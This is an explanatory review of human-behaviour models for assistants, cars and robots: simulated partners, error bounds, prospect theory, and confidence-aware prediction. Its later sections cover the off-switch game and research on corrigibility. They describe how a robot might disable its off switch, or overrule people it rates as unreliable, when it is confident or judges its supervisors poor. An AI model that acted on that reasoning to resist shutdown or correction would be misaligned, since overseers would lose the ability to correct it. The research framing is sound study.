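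The study compared eight simulated people for training the assistant. Two only maximised the score, and one of these approximated Boltzmann rationality. Three were clones trained on different parts of 18 recorded sessions with five people. The other three added piKL to the clones. The table shows four of the eight. *Cross-entropy* measures how badly a model predicts people's actions, so lower is better.

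| Human model | Cross-entropy, people building alone | House completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Score maximiser, roughly Boltzmann-rational | 12.23 | 99% |
| Score maximiser with search | 6.85 | 100% |
| Clone, all recordings | 1.89 | 41% |
| piKL with that clone | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The score maximisers were very poor at predicting people and built much too fast. The clone was the best predictor but built about half as much as people did in the same time. piKL was slightly worse at predicting than the clone but built at nearly a human pace.

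Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested every assistant with all eight. Assistants trained with score maximisers did worst, so a large improvement in prediction did lead to better help. But the piKL models produced the best assistants overall, even though the clone predicted people more accurately. The researchers also accepted less accurate prediction when they tuned piKL. A stronger pull towards the clone would have lowered the cross-entropy from 1.98 to 1.91, but the simulated person would have completed only 65 percent of the house in ten minutes.

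With the chosen piKL model as its partner, the assistant built about a quarter of the house, and the simulated person needed 179 building actions instead of 245. Sixteen real people then built a house under four conditions: alone, with this new assistant, with an assistant that had learned to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper. They rated helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 for the new assistant, 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than alone. Participants liked that it learned from corrections, removing the other wrong blocks after someone had removed one or two.

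This test shows that an assistant can learn to help real people by training with a simulated person based on only 18 sessions. It can't show that piKL was the right human model, because no participant worked with an assistant trained on any of the other seven human models. All the evidence for choosing piKL comes from simulation, where three of the eight test partners were piKL models.

### Why the best predictor was not the best partner

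A prediction score measures how well a model predicts a person's next action in situations that real people have reached, but a simulated partner must act in situations that result partly from its own earlier actions. Suppose a clone has a 1 percent chance at each step of doing something that leads to a situation unlike any in its recordings. After 100 steps, the chance that it has avoided this is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. A training session in Minecraft lasted up to 1,500 steps. Laidlaw and colleagues think this build-up of small errors is why their clones worked so slowly. Planning towards the goal can help a simulated person recover from such errors, but makes its step-by-step predictions slightly less accurate.

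Training can also make a clone's errors worse. An agent that learns by trial and error keeps whatever raises its score, including actions that work only because the clone responds in a way no person would. Carroll and colleagues proposed correcting this by recording people as they play with the current agent, retraining the clone on those games and repeating the process. The recordings would also capture how people treat a machine.

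Some accurate predictions do not help an agent cooperate. Laidlaw and Dragan's Boltzmann policy distribution learns people's habits, but giving AI partners trained on it a memory for those habits barely helped them. For example, knowing that a cook prefers the left-hand pot helps an agent only if it would otherwise have got in the cook's way.

These problems should matter more when a person and a machine work together for an hour than in a single merge, where the car has to predict only one reaction and errors have little time to build up. An engineer choosing a human model for such long tasks should have each candidate do the whole task and compare its pace and mistakes with people's, as Laidlaw and colleagues did, before training a machine to rely on it.

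## How accurate must the model be for cars and robots to be safe?

How accurately an automated car must model people depends on the decision it faces and on how bad the worst outcome is. A car that mispredicts a driver can injure somebody, whereas an AI cook that mispredicts its partner loses the team a few soups. But many errors make no difference to what the car does, so its human model doesn't need to be perfect.

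### What an error costs the merging car

In the merging example, the driver yields with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−4λ)), and merging is better than waiting if λ is above about 0.75. The table gives the average loss per opportunity when the car's model has the wrong λ, compared with a car whose model has the true value.

| λ in the model | True λ | Predicted p | True p | The car | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
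| 1 | 0.5 | 0.982 | 0.881 | merges | 1.50 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.881 | 0.982 | waits | 0.62 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.999994 | 0.982 | merges | 0 |
| 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.954 | 0.951 | merges | 0.03 |

With λ set to 3, the model predicts that a driver will refuse about one merge in 160,000, when the true rate is one in 56. This large error does no harm, because merging is the right decision at either rate. The small error in the last row changes the decision, but it does little harm because merging and waiting are almost equally good there. An error does serious harm only if it changes the decision and the true λ is far from the threshold.

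Higher stakes can make a harmless modelling error dangerous. If the car loses 100 instead of 20 when a merge fails, it should merge only if λ is above 1.15. A car that assumes λ = 3 still merges, but if the true λ is 1, it loses 0.82 per merge on average.

### A general bound

We can put an upper limit on the loss without knowing which errors the model makes. The *total variation distance* between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of outcomes. Suppose that, for every action the car could take, the predicted distribution of the driver's reactions is within total variation distance ε of the true one. Let R be the payoff range, the car's best possible payoff minus its worst.

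We can turn the predicted distribution into the true one by moving at most ε of probability between reactions. This changes an action's expected payoff by at most R times the amount moved, so the model's estimate of any action's expected payoff is off by at most εR.

Now let a be the action that the car chooses and b the action that is really best. Then

true value of a ≥ predicted value of a − εR ≥ predicted value of b − εR ≥ true value of b − 2εR.

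The middle step holds because the car chose a, the action with the highest predicted value. The car therefore loses at most 2εR by using the model instead of the truth.

In the merge, payoffs range from −20 to +1, so R is 21. In the first row of the table, ε is 0.101 and the bound is 4.25, well above the actual loss of 1.50. The gap arises partly because the car's estimate for waiting is exact, so only its estimate for merging can be wrong. That halves the bound to εR, or 2.13.

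The halved bound also gives the accuracy needed to guarantee a given result. To be sure of losing no more than 0.1 per opportunity, the engineers need to know p to within 0.1/21, or about half a percentage point. If the worst payoff is −100, they need to know it to within about a tenth of a point. When 1.8 percent of drivers fail to yield, estimating that rate with 95 percent confidence takes about 3,000 observed merges for the first level of accuracy and about 70,000 for the second. The merges must all come from situations similar enough to share one value of p.

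### Which errors matter

Total variation distance gives errors about all reactions the same weight, even when the reactions have different payoffs. For example, a driver might yield by braking or by changing lanes, with either worth +1 to the car and not yielding worth −20. If a model is wrong by 30 percentage points about how the driver will yield, its estimate of the value of merging is unaffected. If it is wrong by half a percentage point about whether the driver will yield at all, that estimate is off by 0.005 × 21, or 0.105. Yet the first mistake is thousands of times larger when measured by squared error, so the model with the best average score may be the wrong one for the car.

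Markkula and Dogar therefore advise people who build human models to focus on the aspects of behaviour that most affect whether the interaction succeeds. Those aspects depend on the task. When a robot and a person made tea together, it helped to model how quickly people understood the robot's movements. A model of how people move their arms would have been useless, because people could reach for things however they liked. For a robot that hands dishes to a person, modelling arm movements was essential.

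To find the sensitive aspects, they suggest asking how much one could simplify a behaviour before interactions turned out differently. Their simulated lead driver, who never brakes late or too hard, is too simplified by this standard, because following such a driver is safer than following a person. Engineers also use simulated drivers to test automated cars, and a car that passed behind lead drivers like this one might still follow real drivers too closely.

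Markkula and Dogar also distinguish what people prefer to do from what they can do. A household robot with a poor human model may make people act in ways they don't like, which annoys them and means the designers have to revise the robot. A car with a poor model can require another driver to do something impossible. If the car merges 10 metres ahead of a driver who is 10 metres per second faster, the driver has one second to react. A driver who needs a second and a half will hit it, however strongly they prefer to yield. For a merge this tight, the car's model needs accurate reaction times more than an accurate λ.

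Models learned from data may reproduce all the important behaviour, but training doesn't show which behaviour is important. Markkula and Dogar argue that until somebody finds that out, we can't know whether a learned model is fit for its purpose. One remedy they propose is to remove abilities from a model one at a time and test, in simulation and with real people, which removals change the outcome.

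### Drivers at a yellow light

Quantal response leaves out how people judge risk. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) consider an automated car waiting to turn left across the path of an oncoming driver. The driver's light is yellow, and the car has to predict whether the driver will stop.

Their model comes from *prospect theory*, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe how people choose between gambles. It changes both the payoffs and the probabilities. A gain of x feels like xᵃ, and a loss of x feels like −c × xᵇ. If a and b are below 1, each further dollar matters less than the one before, and if c is above 1, losses weigh more than gains of the same size. A probability q receives the weight

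w(q) = q^g / (q^g + (1 − q)^g)^(1/g).

When g is below 1, people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. At g = 0.7, for example, a 5 percent chance has a weight of about 0.11. The model then puts the distorted values into the logit formula.

Suppose a driver who runs a red light has to pay $500, and the light turns red in time 5 percent of the time. Speeding up then costs $25 on average. If stopping makes the driver late and costs $40, speeding up is the better choice. But if the driver weighs the 5 percent as 11 percent, the ticket counts as a loss of about $55, and the driver stops. (This leaves the dollar amounts undistorted, and the $40 is invented.)

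Quantal response can't predict that most drivers will choose the worse of two actions, because the logit formula gives the better one a probability of at least one half, whatever λ is. It is therefore a *misspecified model* here, meaning that no parameter values can make it match the real behaviour, and more data would not help.

Kwon and colleagues put a similar choice to 30 people online, who imagined returning a rental car. The light turned red either 95 percent or 5 percent of the time. Some versions stated the probability, some reported what had happened to earlier cars, and some left people to guess. Most people stopped in every version, even when speeding up had the higher expected payoff. Both models described the choices about equally well when the light usually turned red, but only prospect theory could describe them when it rarely did.

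This is weaker evidence than a successful forecast. Nobody in the survey was driving or stood to lose $500, and Kwon and colleagues seem to have scored both models on the same choices used to fit them, which favours the model with more parameters. The quantal model's error was also on the safe side, because a car that predicted these drivers would speed up would have waited unnecessarily. The dangerous case is a driver who runs the light when the car predicts a stop, and Kwon and colleagues examined that only with simulated drivers. Prospect theory could describe those drivers too, because with different parameters it predicts risk-seeking.

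A second experiment tested whether the better description of people helps a robot. Ten people built towers of cups with a robot arm. A stable tower earned 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 but collapsed 80 percent of the time, so it was worth 21 on average. With the quantal model, the arm prepared for the unstable tower, but people built the stable one in 75 percent of trials, and the arm kept reaching for the cups they wanted. With prospect theory, people finished significantly sooner and the arm travelled significantly less far. Kwon and colleagues took the shorter distance as a sign of safety, because the arm had to change course whenever it got in the way. However, the towers' average values are so close that a quantal model with a low λ gives them nearly equal probabilities. A robot that prepared for both towers might have avoided some of these clashes without prospect theory.

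### Models compared on recorded traffic

Surveys and experiments with cup towers do not show which models describe real drivers. Sarkar and Czarnecki (2020) tested this in *Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games under Bounded Rationality* by comparing 25 models on drone recordings of 3,649 vehicles at a busy intersection in Waterloo, Canada. They treated each left or right turn as a series of games between the turning driver and the vehicles whose paths conflicted with the turn. In each game, the drivers first choose a manoeuvre, such as waiting or turning, and then an exact path and speed.

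Some models contained only level-0 drivers, who consider their own best or worst case and ignore what others want. Some added level-1 drivers. In the rest, drivers aim for a Nash equilibrium but make errors, and they make worse errors less often. (These drivers don't allow for one another's errors, as they would in a quantal response equilibrium.) The Nash models generally fit the recordings best and were best at predicting choices held out from the fitting. Nash equilibrium did badly in the laboratory, but these models included quantal errors, and drivers have far more practice at intersections than students have at unfamiliar games.

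Most versions assumed that drivers consider several paths another vehicle might take, such as the extremes of what it could physically do. The one exception to the pattern came when Sarkar and Czarnecki reduced these paths to a single typical one, and the Nash model became the worst predictor of all 25. A planner without the computing time to consider several paths would do better with the simpler level-0 or level-1 models.

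Precision, λ, depended more on the driver's situation than on the choice of model. In one of the two best-fitting models, λ averaged 28 for drivers preparing to turn left and 386 for drivers in the middle of a right turn. Across all 25 models, the average for drivers preparing to turn left ranged only from 12 to 28. Zhu and colleagues later found in the laboratory that precision also varies from game to game. A car that used one λ for the whole intersection would make overconfident predictions about drivers preparing to turn left.

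Averages can also hide differences between people. Sarkar and Czarnecki warn that an automated car's driving style could put older or disabled road users at disproportionate risk while the overall risk stays within an accepted limit. They recommend investigating the circumstances of rare events as well as counting them.

The later paper *Generalized dynamic cognitive hierarchy models for strategic driving behavior* (Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki, 2021) describes two kinds of level-0 driver, meant to be more realistic. An accommodating driver waits if waiting is safe enough and otherwise goes, and a non-accommodating driver goes if going is safe enough and otherwise waits. The threshold for safe enough varies from driver to driver. They tested the models on 1,678 turns recorded in Canada and Germany. A level-k model built on these drivers matched 51 to 65 percent of the turns, depending on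 the place and the type of turn, compared with 18 to 44 percent for quantal level-k.

The comparison gave the new model an advantage. Quantal level-k used a precision copied from an earlier paper instead of one estimated from the recordings, while the new model could use whichever safety standard matched each turn. Together, the two kinds of level-0 driver matched every turn in the data, but the model doesn't predict which kind a driver will be or when an impatient driver will switch. It is therefore of limited use to a car that has to decide before the other driver acts.

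To handle this uncertainty, they propose that the car keep every driver model and safety standard consistent with what the driver has done so far, then choose the action with the best result against the least favourable of them. The car assumes the worst about which kind of driver it faces, but not about what a driver of that kind will do, so it is less cautious than a car that prepares for every possible move. In simulations of three situations that often lead to crashes, such as pulling out of a parking space, this planner succeeded more often on average than planners based on quantal level-k or on an equilibrium. The rule would still be strict for the merging car, which would wait as long as it could not exclude λ = 0.5, even if that value had a probability of only 1 percent.

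### Lowering confidence when predictions fail

If no single model is right about everyone, a robot can at least respond when its model starts to fail. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) develops a method for this with a small drone that crosses a room where a person is walking. The drone's model assumes the person takes the shortest path to a known goal, with logit errors.

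Fisac and colleagues interpret a low λ as low confidence in the model. A drone that doesn't know about a puddle of coffee can't explain why somebody steps around it, and its later predictions about this person deserve less trust. Several times a second, the drone

1. updates the probabilities of about ten possible values of λ by Bayes' rule, giving older observations less weight,
2. uses them to calculate where the person may be at each future moment,
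3. looks for an efficient path on which the probability of a collision never exceeds 1 percent at any moment.

For the third step, the drone also allows for wind and other disturbances. It surrounds each point of the path with a box that is certain to contain the drone, and counts a collision if the person could touch any part of that box.

In a simplified example, a person can step straight ahead, left or right, and each sideways step makes the route one metre longer. At λ = 10 the person goes straight 99.99 percent of the time, and at λ = 0.05 the three directions are almost equally likely. The drone initially assigns a 99 percent probability to λ = 10, so its estimate of the probability of a step to the left is about 0.3 percent, and it can fly there.

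Now the person steps left. This is about 7,200 times as likely at λ = 0.05 as at λ = 10, so the probability that λ is 10 falls from 99 percent to 1.4 percent. The predicted probability of another step to the left rises to 32 percent, so the drone has to keep clear. The drone doesn't need to model why the person turned. If it gives old observations as much weight as new ones, the person then has to take eight steps straight ahead before the probability of a step to the left is below 1 percent again.

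Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated drone. They compared their method, which adapts λ, with drones that kept λ fixed at 0.05 or 10. All three drones did about equally well when people walked straight to a known goal. When people walked around a coffee spill that the drone didn't know about, the adaptive drone almost always kept a safe distance, while the other two came closer to the person and took longer. In a third test, people went to two known goals and then to an unknown one. All three drones kept similar distances, but the adaptive one arrived several seconds sooner. Because the two fixed values are extremes, the tests don't measure how much the method gains over a sensible fixed value in between.

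Even the drone that always assigned low confidence to its model came too close at the coffee spill. The logit formula may be part of the reason, because at a low λ it predicts that people will change direction at random. In the simplified example with λ = 0.05, the probability of five steps in a row to the left is only 0.4 percent. The drone would therefore treat a place five steps to the left as safe, but a person heading for a door there will certainly reach it. This is another example of the problem of repeated mistakes. The drone can correct its path as the person gets closer, but only if it has time.

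The method also can't predict movements that its designers left out. The drone's model only allows people to stand still or walk at about one metre per second, so it rules out a child running across the room at every value of λ. Because the 1 percent limit applies to each moment separately, the risk over a whole flight can be higher. Fisac and colleagues accept this because the drone keeps replanning.

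### Too cautious to move

A robot that allows for a wider range of human movements has fewer paths it can treat as safe. To use invented numbers, if each person in a corridor has a 0.3 percent chance of stepping into the robot's way, and the robot accepts a total risk of 1 percent, it can pass three people (0.9 percent) but stops for four (1.2 percent). In a crowded railway station, it might never move. Roboticists call this the *freezing robot problem*.

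A better model is often a better way to get the robot moving than a lower safety standard. People can cross crowded stations because they make room for one another, and a model that leaves this out overestimates the danger of moving. Fisac and colleagues leave it out deliberately, assuming that people won't react to their drone at all. That makes sense for a small machine that is supposed to stay out of everyone's way, but the same assumption could leave a delivery robot stuck in a crowd.

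Amiri and Hosseinzadeh (2025), in *Safe and Efficient Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Unconcerned Humans*, examined this by simulating a person and a robot whose paths cross. When the person looked ahead and planned around the robot, the predicted range of the person's positions was narrow and both took short, smooth paths. When the person didn't look ahead, the range was wide and the robot made a detour. Letting the robot predict further into the future helped at first but did not make up the difference. The simulated person's behaviour seems to have changed along with the robot's model of it, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of a better model.

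Relying on people to make room is dangerous if they haven't seen the robot. Amiri and Hosseinzadeh therefore have the robot estimate whether the person is trying to avoid it. The robot compares the person's movements with those expected of somebody who cares about their distance from the robot and of somebody who doesn't, and updates the probability of each by Bayes' rule. This would let the merging car distinguish drivers who are looking at their phones from drivers who have seen it and are merely imprecise, whereas lowering λ treats both alike.

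Dang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) measured how much caution this kind of method can involve. In *Dynamic Game-Theoretical Decision-Making Framework for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction with Human Bounded Rationality*, they simulated an automated car meeting a pedestrian where there are no traffic lights. The car estimates both the pedestrian's level of reasoning and their λ. In one test, the car was 34 metres away and predicted that the pedestrian would wait. When the pedestrian stepped out instead, the car sharply lowered its estimate of λ and braked at about 3 metres per second squared, compared with about 0.3 when the pedestrian waited.

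They then ran 100 starting situations, taken from a virtual-reality experiment with human drivers, 100 times each. The car gave way in 75 percent of the runs, compared with 51 percent for the human drivers. Its average speed was still slightly higher than theirs. But the car hit the simulated pedestrian in 0.15 percent of the runs, or about one in 670, which would be far too high a rate on real streets. The simulated pedestrians also followed the same kind of model that the car used to predict them, so its predictions would probably be wrong more often with real pedestrians.

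A driving planner can also apply the idea without λ, by tracking how often its recent predictions were wrong. *Driving is a Game* (2025) describes a planner that revises its predictions of other drivers as it works out its own plan. If earlier revisions have often been wrong, it makes smaller ones. On two driving benchmarks, this improved the *time to collision*, the time left before two vehicles would crash if neither changed course. The improvement was much larger for lane changes, where drivers interact more and a small prediction error can quickly become dangerous.

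Earlier robots were cautious partly because their computers were slow. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) reports that robots using confidence-aware prediction had to move slowly and dealt with at most two people, because the program went through every position a person could reach. Lu and colleagues instead simulate many possible futures at once on a graphics processor. In each future, the goal and λ are drawn from the robot's current beliefs and stay fixed throughout. The robot then counts how many simulated people end up in each place.

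The method runs 125 times a second, about 300 times as fast as an equivalent program on an ordinary processor. Someone walking at one metre per second moves only 8 millimetres between predictions, so the robot can respond almost at once to a change of direction and can leave less room in advance. Lu and colleagues demonstrated the method with a real robot that moved among several people with different goals. Because each simulated person keeps one goal, the method can also predict a determined walk across the room, but only towards a goal on the robot's list.

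Faster prediction helps only if the robot still has something safe to do. A drone can fly around a person, and a robot in a shop can stop. The merging car can wait if it hasn't started to move over and still has some lane left. Once it is halfway across the line, it may discover too late that its model was wrong, so it needs an accurate estimate of p before it moves.

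## When should an AI system defer to people who make mistakes?

An automated car that can't determine whether it is safe to merge could leave the decision to the person inside. That person makes mistakes too, so whether the car should defer depends on its estimate of how often they would be right. The same estimate matters when somebody tries to switch an AI system off, because a system that rates its supervisors as unreliable has a reason to ignore them.

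### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study this decision with a game between a robot and a person. The robot is considering an action and isn't sure whether the person would want it. It can

- act without asking, for example by disabling its off switch
- switch itself off, which is worth 0
- propose the action and wait, while the person either allows it or switches the robot off.

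The robot tries to maximise the person's payoff. The person knows what the action is worth to them but can't fully write their preferences down for the robot.

Suppose a robot's action is worth +10 to a person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting without asking then has an expected value of 2. A person who always judges correctly will allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so deferring to them is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfect judge is never worse than acting without asking or not acting at all. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, because the person's decision gives the robot free information.

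Now suppose the person judges correctly only with probability s. Then

value of deferring = 0.6 × s × 10 − 0.4 × (1 − s) × 10 = 10s − 4.

The expected payoff from deferring is more than 2 only if s, the probability that the person chooses correctly, is above 0.6. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also models people with a single probability of choosing correctly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the logit formula instead. With payoffs of +10 and −10, an s of 0.6 corresponds to a λ of about 0.04 in that formula.

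If the person is right 90 percent of the time but the robot estimates 55 percent, it values deferring at 1.5. It therefore acts and gets 2 on average, when deferring would have been worth 5. Underrating the person also takes away their control. As with the car that stops merging after one refusal, the robot gets no evidence that it was wrong. The loss from overrating the person is smaller in this example. If the robot estimates 90 percent and the true figure is 55 percent, it defers and gets 1.5 on average instead of 2.

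### Confidence and stakes

The robot's confidence in its own judgement matters as much as its estimate of the person's reliability. If the robot gives probability q to the action being good, and the person judges actions correctly with probability s, the two options can be compared directly. When a good action gains 10 and a bad one loses 10, acting is worth 20q − 10 on average and deferring is worth 10(q + s − 1). If q is above one half, deferring is better only if s is greater than q. A robot that is 99 percent sure the action is good would therefore overrule a person who is right 98 percent of the time.

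Sometimes we want an AI system to overrule a person. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an automated car taking a toddler to preschool alone shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But an overconfident robot will also overrule competent adults. If it puts q at 0.95 when the true value is 0.6, it overrules a person who is right 90 percent of the time and again gets 2 instead of 5.

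Unequal stakes can make deferring worthwhile even for a confident robot. Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.99 and −500 with probability 0.01, and the person judges it correctly with probability s. Acting is worth 4.9 and deferring is worth 14.9s − 5, so the robot should defer if s is above about 0.66. This calculation assumes that the person is equally good at recognising good and bad actions. A supervisor who approves everything would be right 99 percent of the time but would never prevent the loss.

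Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a more general condition for a robot whose uncertainty about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

gain from deferring = σ² × S − |μ| × C.

S is the average rate at which the person's probability of allowing the action rises with its value, and C is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of the person's knowledge, which disappears if the robot is certain of the action's value or if the person's decisions don't depend on that value. The second term is what the robot would lose if it were overruled equally often but at random.

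In simulations, the robot was less useful when it was made more uncertain than the evidence justified so that it would always defer. The loss grew with the number of actions it could choose from.

### For and against obedience

The person in the off-switch game can only allow or stop an action. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) consider a person who gives a series of orders, from which the robot can learn what the person wants.

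Suppose somebody always prefers coffee to tea but presses the wrong button one morning in five. A robot that follows every order serves the right drink 80 percent of the time. A second robot is given the error rate and starts with even odds on which drink the person prefers. After eight orders for coffee and two for tea, it calculates odds of 4⁶ (4,096) to 1 that the person prefers coffee. It then serves coffee every day, which is always the right drink.

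Now suppose the person never presses the wrong button but wants tea on hot days, which are one day in five. The record of orders looks the same. The obedient robot now always serves the right drink, but a robot that corrects orders without considering the weather will treat every order for tea as a mistake and serve the wrong drink on every hot day.

Milli and colleagues prove that if a person sometimes gives bad orders, a robot that infers the person's preferences as well as possible from their orders will do better than one that simply obeys. The less rational the person, the larger this advantage eventually becomes, though the robot takes longer to learn. In the long run, the robot follows only the orders that are best for the person. The proof requires that the robot shares the person's goals, that the preferences stay fixed, and that the robot's models of both preferences and errors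 are correct.

The argument for obedience is that these models will be wrong. In simulations, robots that ignored some of the features people cared about disobeyed too often and could do worse than obedient robots. Robots that considered extra, irrelevant features were more obedient than they needed to be, but still ended up with the full advantage over obedient robots. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving a robot too rich a model of preferences rather than too simple a one.

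A wrong λ did less harm when the robot ignored its earlier beliefs and chose the preferences that made the observed orders most probable. Doubling λ has the same effect as doubling every payoff, so if this robot assumes a λ of 1 when the true value is 0.5, it estimates every preference at half its real strength but still ranks the options correctly. A robot that also uses its earlier beliefs can rank them wrongly, because λ determines how much weight it gives to the orders. The robot in the off-switch game had the same problem when it weighed the person's judgement against its own.

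This simpler robot can also test its model of human preferences. If the model is adequate, the robot should follow nearly any first order, because some set of preferences would usually make that order the best choice. Milli and colleagues have the robot obey for a trial period while it checks how often its model could account for a first order. If that share is well below 100 percent, the model probably lacks important features and the robot keeps obeying. In simulation, this helped robots whose models lacked features and barely reduced the performance of the others after the trial.

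Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience until their models are better. I find the second claim more convincing, because a robot that passes this test may still have a wrong model of people's errors.

### When each side knows something different

A robot may have good reason not to defer even to a person who makes no mistakes. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that has code for deleting a person's files. The person knows whether the old or new version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows which version the code is for. All four combinations of system version and code version are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

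| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person's best policy is to allow the code on version 2.0 and stop it on version 1.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75, because legacy code can do little damage.

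In this example, one message telling the person which code the assistant has would solve the problem. The person could then allow exactly the two good combinations, for an average of 2, and the assistant could always defer. Garber and colleagues prove that this works whenever the assistant can pass on everything it has observed. When communication is limited, however, allowing one more message can make an assistant that always deferred hardly ever defer. Giving the person more information can also reduce deference, because it changes which decisions are best left to the person.

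Most of these results assume a perfectly rational person who draws conclusions from the fact that the assistant asked. Garber and colleagues also consider a person who doesn't draw such conclusions, whom they compare to a level-1 player. Giving this person more information could still make the assistant defer less, and it could now also lower the payoff.

### Can deference depend less on the human model?

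The off-switch game is also limited by its assumptions that asking has no downside and that the person is the robot's only source of information about what they want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) also stresses that the result holds only if the robot has a correct model of people and good grounds for its uncertainty.

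Several recent papers try to base deference on something other than the system's uncertainty about what the person wants. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) argues that the off-switch result applies only to an AI system that is already trying to maximise a person's payoff, and that nobody knows how to build one reliably. It proposes a way to modify any goal so that the system accepts changes to that goal. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), the system repeatedly chooses whether to act or ask, and its incentive to ask comes from rewards it has learned. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) specifies a small set of reward functions that guarantee deference in an adapted version of Garber and colleagues' game.

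If such methods work outside these models, a system could underrate people without taking away their control. But a system that defers to people no matter how it rates them will also defer to a toddler.

### One choice, opposite preferences

An AI system's inferences about people's wishes depend on its model of their limits, as with the two law students in ARCHES. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a hand of poker in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). Alice has a full house, which only one unlikely hand could beat, but her opponent Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand, and the winner takes the money.

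Alice may have called because she wants the money and judged from the cards that she would probably win. Or she may have called because she wants to charm Bob by letting him win, and judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two preferences are opposites in this situation, yet both explain the call. An observer will conclude that she wants money if they assume she trusts the odds, or that she wants to charm Bob if they assume she trusts her reading of people.

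We could learn more by watching Alice when she knows Bob's cards, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that in general more observation is not enough to work out what a person wants. They describe a person as a *reward function*, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the person's errors. Any reward function fits any behaviour if we choose the right planner, so a system could predict everything a person will ever do and still be unable to identify what the person wants.

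When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. They show that some absurd explanations of a person's behaviour are about as simple as any explanation can be. In one, the person wants nothing and happens to behave this way. In another, the person plans perfectly and wants only to do what they do. For any sensible explanation, there is also an equally simple one in which the person wants the opposite and plans as badly as possible.

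The logit formula has the same problem. If we reverse the sign of λ and of every payoff, exp(λV) doesn't change. A driver with a λ of 1 who thinks yielding is better by 4 therefore behaves exactly like a driver with a λ of −1 who thinks yielding is worse by 4.

### How serious is the problem?

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible explanation is more complicated than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how strongly each bias affects each kind of decision. This is the weakest part of their argument. A sensible explanation could be very complicated and still be the shortest way to generate a person's behaviour, if that behaviour comes from wants and limited reasoning. The same argument would also apply to physics, where one could explain the history of the universe by a law that lists every event, yet few people conclude that simplicity is no help in finding physical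 laws.

This reply doesn't rule out the explanation with opposite preferences, which is always as simple as the correct one. To rule it out, we have to assume that people tend to choose what they want, as quantal response does by requiring λ to be positive. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of premise a *normative assumption*, which we can't get from observation alone. A positive λ rules out the driver who wants to crash, but it doesn't settle what Alice wants, because she chooses well in both explanations. To settle that, we also need assumptions about what she believes.

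People evidently share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about what someone else wants. GPT-4o's inferences about preferences closely match people's, so language models may have learned some of these assumptions from human writing, whether or not they are correct.

An AI system's wrong assumptions about people's errors can do more harm than the errors themselves. *Human irrationality* (2021), by Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan, simulates people with various known biases. In one example, a person goes to a nearby reward because they don't look far enough ahead to see a better one further away. A robot that assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the nearby reward is at least nearly as good as the distant one. Across the simulations, using the wrong model of errors damaged the robot's inferences much more than the differences between biases did.

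### Do small modelling errors stay small?

No model of a person will be perfect, so in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) ask whether a slightly wrong model leads to only slightly wrong inferences about the person's preferences. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its predictions and the person's behaviour.

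The first, discouraging result is that when actions vary continuously, a model of a person can be almost exactly right in every situation and still lead a robot to infer preferences that are very far from the truth. The proof uses a hypothetical person who behaves as the model predicts except at the precise actions the robot happens to observe. Suppose that, under one unusual set of preferences, this person is a billion times more likely to take an observed action than the model assumes. If the exception covers a narrow enough range of actions, it barely affects the measured divergence between the model and the person's behaviour, but it completely changes what the robot should infer.

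Real people are unlikely to have biases that match a robot's data so exactly. Hong and colleagues' second result excludes such cases by assuming that probabilities change smoothly and consistently with preferences. For example, if somebody already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better must never make them switch to vanilla. The technical condition is *strong log-concavity*, and it gives the bound

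average squared error in the preferences ≤ (2/c) × average divergence,

where c is larger when the probabilities depend more sharply on the preferences. Since the left side is a squared error, the divergence has to fall to a quarter of its value to halve the guaranteed error. The condition isn't always true, and Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates it.

Experiments then tested whether errors stay small in practice. In simulated mazes, people overestimated their control over where they went or cared too much about immediate rewards. In Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft to a landing pad, simulated players misjudged the engine's power or were still learning. In each case, a smaller divergence went with a smaller error in the inferred preferences.

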